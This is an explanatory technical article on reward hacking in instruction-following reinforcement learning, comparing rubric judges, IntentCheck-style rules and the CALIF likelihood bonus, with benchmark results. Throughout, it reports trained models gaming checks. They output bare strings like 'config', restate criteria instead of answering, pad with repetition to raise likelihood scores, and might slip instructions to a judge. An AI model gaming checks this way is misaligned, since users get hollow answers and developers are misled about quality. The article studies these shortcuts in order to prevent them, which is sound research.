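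Experts can include requirements in a rubric that the user never stated. In one example from Mehta and colleagues, a user who fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish asks for help improving their Spanish. A literal rubric would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. The experts therefore read several responses and write down what the user wants, and why, before they write any criteria.

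The share of criteria about content still matters. If 15 of a prompt's 20 equally weighted criteria concern form, a response that meets only those 15 earns 0.75. A long rubric can give the user's main request very little weight unless it splits that request into several criteria or weights it more heavily.

### Responses that only claim to meet a criterion

A judge may accept a response that claims to meet a criterion without meeting it. For example, if the criterion requires a detailed explanation of how yeast makes bread rise, a judge may accept "This response provides a detailed explanation of how yeast makes bread rise", which repeats the criterion's wording without explaining anything.

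Models do produce text like this. In a run without IntentCheck, Guo and colleagues' model had to write a dialogue about technology with concise questions and detailed answers, using exactly three bullet points. The model used the requirements as its response, with "a concise question" as the second bullet and "provides a detailed explanation of technology" as the third. A judge that looks for words from the criterion might accept such text, though this example doesn't show that a good judge would.

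Rubric authors can test for this before training. Mehta and colleagues have an expert grade a reference response by hand and check that the judge agrees. The expert then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. A useful edit would be to replace the explanation with a claim to have given one. Mehta and colleagues also put the correct answer into factual criteria, so the judge can compare the response with it instead of relying on memory. "Names carbon dioxide as the gas that makes bread rise" is harder to satisfy with an empty claim than "explains the chemistry correctly".

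The tests also identify judges that are too strict. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". The experts rewrote the criterion to define alliteration more precisely.

He et al. add criteria to the reward specifically to discourage exploitation. A criterion could, for instance, penalise responses that contain comments on their own quality. But the policy can learn to replace a penalised phrase with another, so someone still has to read samples during training.

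The judge might also treat text in the response as an instruction, so a response could sway it by telling it which verdict to give. Goldstein and colleagues saw a related mistake when they used a language model to reword their prompts. When the prompt asked for a document in German with emoji, the model sometimes wrote the reworded prompt itself in German with emoji.

### The cost of asking a judge

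Judges take more compute than code checks. VerIF used eight GPUs to run QwQ-32B as a judge. Scoring a batch of 512 responses took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. VerIF then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on QwQ's verdicts, which needed only one GPU and took 120 seconds per batch. The model trained with this smaller judge scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 for the model trained with QwQ.

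Guo and colleagues also ran their judge on eight additional GPUs, which doubled the hardware for the run with a 7-billion-parameter model. Under their rule, a response that fails a code check scores 0 regardless of the judge's verdict, so if 30% of responses pass the code checks, a developer can skip the judge for the other 70%. LIFT-Train doesn't allow this, because content earns credit even when a code check fails. It also makes a separate call for each judged requirement, so a document with four sections and two such requirements in each needs eight calls.

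Expert rubrics require human work. The ComplexConstraints training set has at least 10 criteria per prompt, so it needed at least 10,000 in total, and a second expert reviewed each prompt. Goldstein and colleagues generated 34,258 training examples automatically, but had less control over whether each requirement makes sense. An IntentCheck prompt needs no new criteria for each request, so it is the easiest of these designs to add to an existing set of code-checked prompts.

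## Keeping responses likely under the request alone

Yoon and colleagues protect response quality without a judge by using the probability that the model, before reinforcement learning, would have written the response if it had seen only the request. If the request is to explain a Python function, a three-sentence explanation is fairly probable and "Config" is improbable. Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), adjusts the constraint reward according to that probability. The adjusted reward produced the musical definitions with "!?!?" in front of them.

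### The factor that the constraint reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The left side is the probability of the response given both the request and the constraint. On the right, p(c | y, x) is the probability that the response meets the constraint, and p(y | x) is the probability of the response given the request alone. The denominator is the same for every response, so it has no effect on which response is most probable. In logarithms:

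log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) + constant

The constraint reward stands in for log p(c | y, x), and nothing in it stands in for log p(y | x).

For a single pass-or-fail constraint, the distribution on the left side is the one we would get by asking the model thousands of times why bread rises, without any constraint, and keeping only the answers that happen to contain exactly five numbers. Nearly all of those answers would be about bread. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the same kind of target for yes-or-no requirements such as never cursing. Texts that break the requirement get a probability of zero, and all others keep their original probabilities relative to each other. Maximising a reward alone does not preserve these relative probabilities, because the best policy can put all its probability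 on any text with the highest reward, such as "0 1 2 3 4" under the constraint reward.

Constraint training makes responses less likely under the request. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-likelihood per token fell from −1.50 to −5.91, so the probability of a typical token dropped from about 22% to 0.3%. The Olmo 3 checkpoints from after reinforcement learning also wrote less likely responses than those from before it.

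### Rewarding likelihood directly

The obvious fix is to add the missing term to the reward. Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B with

reward = V + 0.1 × exp(L), if V > 0

where V is the constraint reward and L is the response's average log-likelihood per token, given the request alone. Since exp(L) lies between 0 and 1, the bonus never exceeds 0.1.

The model learned to write predictable text, which raised L from −1.50 to −0.68. Yoon and colleagues call this likelihood inflation. This is the model mentioned earlier that wrote long responses with low ratings. Its quality fell to 1.91, lower than the 2.16 under the constraint reward alone, and its responses averaged 1,677 tokens, not far from the limit of 2,048. Only 17.7% of its two-token sequences were distinct, down from 71.3% before training.

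Repetition raises L because L is an average over tokens. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with a log-likelihood of −1.5 each, and the model then repeats a phrase for 300 more tokens, which average −0.1 because they are easy to predict. L rises from −1.5 to (−150 − 30) / 400 = −0.45, and the bonus nearly triples from 0.022 to 0.064.

Bayes' rule uses the probability of the whole response rather than a per-token average, but using that total would cause the opposite problem by favouring short responses. The one-token response "config" at −6 has a total log-probability of −6, while a 50-token explanation at −1.5 per token has a total of −75, so the term as derived would strongly favour "config". Dividing by length removes that preference but allows padding to raise the reward. The derivation therefore supports including likelihood in the reward but doesn't determine how to include it.

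Earlier research had found similar problems with highly probable text. According to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), human writing has a lower probability per word than the text a model finds by searching for the most probable continuation, and models assign high probability to repetition loops. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 sentences of varying likelihood. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, a pattern they named the likelihood trap. They proposed discarding any generated text above a likelihood cut-off.

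Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) suggest in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that good text carries about as much information as natural language does on average, and that much more or much less makes it worse. If so, a reward should favour a middle range of likelihoods.

### A range for each prompt

CALIF sets the range separately for each prompt:

1. Before reinforcement learning, sample one response to the full prompt and one response to the request alone, both from the reference policy.
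2. Compute L for both, given the request alone. The response to the full prompt sets the lower bound, L₀, and the response to the request alone sets the upper bound, L₁.
3. During training, run the checkers on each new response and compute its L in the same way.
4. Set the reward according to this table:

| L of the new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below L₀ | V |
| From L₀ to L₁ | V + 0.1, or 0 if V is 0 |
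| Above L₁ | 0 |

Sometimes L₀ is higher than L₁, which leaves no range. The response then earns V if its L is at most L₁, and 0 otherwise.

The lower bound represents how closely the model kept to the request before training, while also trying to meet the constraint. The upper bound represents an ordinary answer with no constraint. A response more predictable than that may be so because it repeats itself.

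In the example about relativistic speed, the untrained model's explanation had an L of −1.25. The two-sentence response from the constraint-trained model had −5.05, and the CALIF model's explanation, which the judge rated 7 out of 10, had −0.84. With bounds of −1.25 and −0.80 (the upper one is invented), the two-sentence response would earn V and the CALIF response V + 0.1 if V was positive.

Training prompts have at most five constraints, so meeting one more adds at least 0.2 to V. A bonus of 0.1 can't make up for a missed constraint. Below the upper bound, likelihood therefore affects the ranking only among responses that meet the same number of constraints.

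The method adds little computation. The reference policy is usually in memory already for the KL penalty, and scoring each finished response takes one extra forward pass, which is much faster than generating text. For models that reason before answering, Yoon and colleagues score only the final answer.

### How a bonus of 0.1 can matter

Judged by average reward, CALIF shouldn't work very well. In the earlier invented example, full answers pass 30% of the time and bare ones 95%. If every full answer is within the range, full answers earn an average of 0.30 × 1.1 = 0.33, and bare ones earn 0.95. Full answers would have to pass more than about 86% of the time to earn a higher average than bare ones.

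GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why the bonus does more than that. Take a group of eight responses that all pass, four of them within the range and four below it. The rewards are four 1.1s and four 1.0s, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The advantages are:

within the range: (1.1 − 1.05) / 0.05 = +1

below the range: (1.0 − 1.05) / 0.05 = −1

Under the constraint reward alone, all eight advantages would be zero. With the bonus, the group pushes the model towards likelier answers as strongly as a group with four passes and four failures pushes it towards passing. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages. Without the division, the original bonus would give advantages of only +0.05 and −0.05.

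This is an inference, because Yoon and colleagues don't analyse the advantages or specify whether they used the division. They trained with the open-source library verl, whose documentation, *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* (2025), lists the division as a setting that users switch off for one variant of the algorithm. The inference fits a sweep on Qwen3-1.7B, in which CALIF raised the pass rate and preserved quality at every bonus from 0.001 to 1.0. The size of the bonus still had some effect, since larger bonuses raised the pass rate less.

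Other work has found the same amplification. In a recommender system described in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), an item named by one of 40 people could receive the same advantage as an item named by all 40, though the paper treats this as a worst case. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that the division also amplifies noise when rewards are close together. Removing the division when training with a reward model raised a model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 48.74 to 52.57. CALIF's bounds depend on two randomly sampled responses, so some of the differences the division amplifies will be due to chance.

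The bonus matters much less in groups with failures. If two responses pass within the range, one thin response passes below it and five fail, their advantages are +1.35, +1.16 and −0.77 respectively, so the thin response is still strongly reinforced. If the thin response is the only one that passes, its advantage is +2.65, the same as under the constraint reward alone. Most of the protection must therefore come from groups where responses tie on constraints. Perhaps the model learns to keep writing full answers on easy prompts and carries that habit over to hard ones, the reverse of what happens under the constraint reward.

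### Pass rates, quality and other tests

The table gives averages over the five Qwen3 and Tülu 3 settings. The last three rows are averages of the scores that Yoon and colleagues list for each setting:

| Average over five settings | Before training | Constraint reward alone | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench pass rate (%) | 26.98 | 44.93 | 34.64 |
| IFBench response quality | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
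| AdvancedIF, all criteria met (%) | 28.33 | 27.63 | 31.81 |
| ComplexBench utility | 57.68 | 51.41 | 57.58 |
| ComplexBench format | 53.38 | 55.99 | 54.38 |

CALIF kept quality at its original level (the 0.08 rise is too small to count as an improvement) and raised the pass rate by 7.66 points, 43% of the gain from the constraint reward alone. Some of the 10.29-point difference must come from shortcuts that no user would want, but nobody has measured how much.

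Across AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, the CALIF models beat their starting points in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for the constraint reward alone. Three of the five exceptions were drops of less than one point on ComplexBench's utility score, the closest of these scores to response quality. The models seem to have become better at following instructions without becoming more useful in other respects. The 3.5-point gain on AdvancedIF is the most persuasive result, because many of that benchmark's criteria concern content that no checker in the training data covers.

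Yoon and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol compare the two trained versions of each model, showing it each pair of responses in both orders. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and lost 222, with the rest counted as ties. Part of that margin could come from the other versions obeying more constraints, which lowers quality somewhat even when a response takes no shortcuts.

The Tülu model trained with CALIF passed 29.78% of IFBench prompts. The same starting model reached 30% when trained with Pyatkin and colleagues' reward-model gate. The two methods use very different signals of quality but retained a similar, modest amount of constraint learning. Differences in training and testing rule out a closer comparison.

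### Removing one of the bounds

The ablations, all on Qwen3-1.7B, show what each bound contributes:

| Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench | Pass rate (%) | Quality | L | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| No lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| No upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, every passing response gets the bonus, no matter how unlikely it is, so "config" and a full explanation both earn 1.1. As a result, the model ends up with the same quality rating as under the constraint reward alone.

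Without the upper bound, responses become longer and more predictable, and quality falls by about half a point. The damage is much milder than when likelihood itself was the reward. Once a response is above the lower bound, the bonus is fixed, so further repetition doesn't increase it.

Because each bound comes from a single sampled response, Yoon and colleagues also estimated the bounds from eight responses of each kind, trying a narrower and a wider range based on the uncertainty in the averages. The narrower range gave a quality of 4.04 and a pass rate of 28.67%, and the wider range gave 4.00 and 30.67%, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a lucky sample. The method also improved pass rates and largely preserved quality without the KL penalty, so the penalty is unlikely to explain the result.

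### Comparison with judge rewards

For comparison, Yoon and colleagues gave the same bonus of 0.1 to any response that met at least one constraint and scored above a judge's average rating. The judge was either the untrained model itself or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Starting model and reward | IFBench pass rate (%) | IFBench quality | AdvancedIF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 32.92 |
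| Tülu 3 8B, judged by itself | 28.11 | 4.64 | 30.18 |
| Tülu 3 8B, 30B judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 28.94 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 | 46.19 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, judged by itself | 39.33 | 5.23 | 44.20 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, 30B judge | 41.00 | 5.32 | 46.93 |

The judge rewards gave higher response quality than CALIF in three of the four runs. The comparison somewhat favours the judge rewards, because the training judges used the same prompt as the final quality rating, though a different model did the final rating. CALIF had the highest pass rate for both models. Across all 11 measures, it was the best of the three rewards on 10 for Tülu and on 7 for Qwen. Some gaps are small. For Qwen, CALIF's 2.33-point lead in pass rate over the 30B judge is about the size of the variation between repeated tests.

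These runs cover only one mild way of using a judge, since the only penalty for a thin response that passed was missing the bonus. Nobody has compared CALIF with a stricter rule such as IntentCheck.

CALIF has a clearer advantage in compute and memory. A judge has to generate a rating for each response, and using the larger judge also required keeping a 30-billion-parameter model in memory. CALIF needs two extra responses per training prompt, about 191,000 in total, but a developer generates them only once.

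### Whether a likely response is an answer

CALIF relies on answers tending to be likely given the request and shortcuts unlikely, and never tests whether a response answers the request. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, measured a related link in a Llama 2 model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They compared a reward model's score for each response with the response's log-probability under the model before that training. The rank correlation was 0.38, so likelihood was a weak guide to the quality of a single response.

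The correlation reversed when Tan and colleagues compared whole collections of responses, sampled with different methods and at different levels of randomness. Collections with a higher average likelihood had lower average rewards, with a correlation of −0.93. This supports CALIF's use of an upper bound, but only indirectly, because Tan and colleagues used the probability of the whole response rather than an average per token, and a reward model rather than a judge.

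A weak guide may be enough to detect a crude shortcut, because CALIF doesn't need to rank two good explanations, and "Config" and the two-sentence response on relativistic speed are far less likely than normal answers. But a model could learn to keep a bad response within the range. For example, ten tokens of stuffed keywords at −6 each, followed by 60 tokens of repetition at −0.1 each, average about −0.94, which could easily fall between the bounds. Qwen3-1.7B doesn't seem to have learned to do this, since 69.8% of its two-token sequences were distinct after CALIF training, nearly as many as before. Longer training or a larger model might give a different result.

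### What the reference policy has to do well

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the upper bound assumes a reference policy that already answers requests well. If that policy gives vague or mistaken answers, the range will favour text about as likely as those answers, and nothing in the reward will correct the mistakes.

The lower bound depends on how the reference policy handles constraints. If a developer applied CALIF to a model that already takes shortcuts, the reference response to the full prompt might be "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The lower bound would then be as low as that response's likelihood, and similar responses would earn the bonus. CALIF is better suited to preventing shortcuts than to removing them, so the reference policy should predate any training that encouraged them.

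### Good answers outside the range

Some constraints make every good answer unlikely under the request alone. The 31-word tiramisu recipe with no repeated word, for example, is an improbable reply to a plain request for a recipe. The untrained model would probably ignore this hard rule and write an ordinary recipe, which would set a high lower bound. The 31-word recipe would still earn the constraint reward but not the bonus, so CALIF would again give it the same reward as the single word "Tiramisu".

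When a prompt has several constraints, an ordinary recipe could even get the bonus for meeting an easy constraint while breaking the ban on repetition. The bonus often favours wording that the hardest constraints rule out, which may be one reason CALIF improves the pass rate less.

The upper bound can penalise good answers to easy constraints. A ban on exclamation marks hardly changes how a model writes, so at the start of training the new response and the two reference responses are effectively three draws from the same distribution. The new response then has a 50% chance of scoring above L₁ and earning 0, even if it passes the check and answers the request perfectly. It has only a one-in-six chance of falling within the range. Estimating L₁ from more responses would make the bound more stable, but about half of ordinary answers would still score above the average. A bound set well above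 that average would penalise fewer of them and might still catch severe repetition.

The published tests can't show whether these problems grow or shrink with scale, because none of the trained models has more than 8 billion parameters. A stronger model could meet hard constraints in more natural wording, so more of its good answers would fall within the range, but it might also find responses that exploit the range. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* is a recent preprint, and as of early October 2026 no other group appears to have published a replication or a reply.
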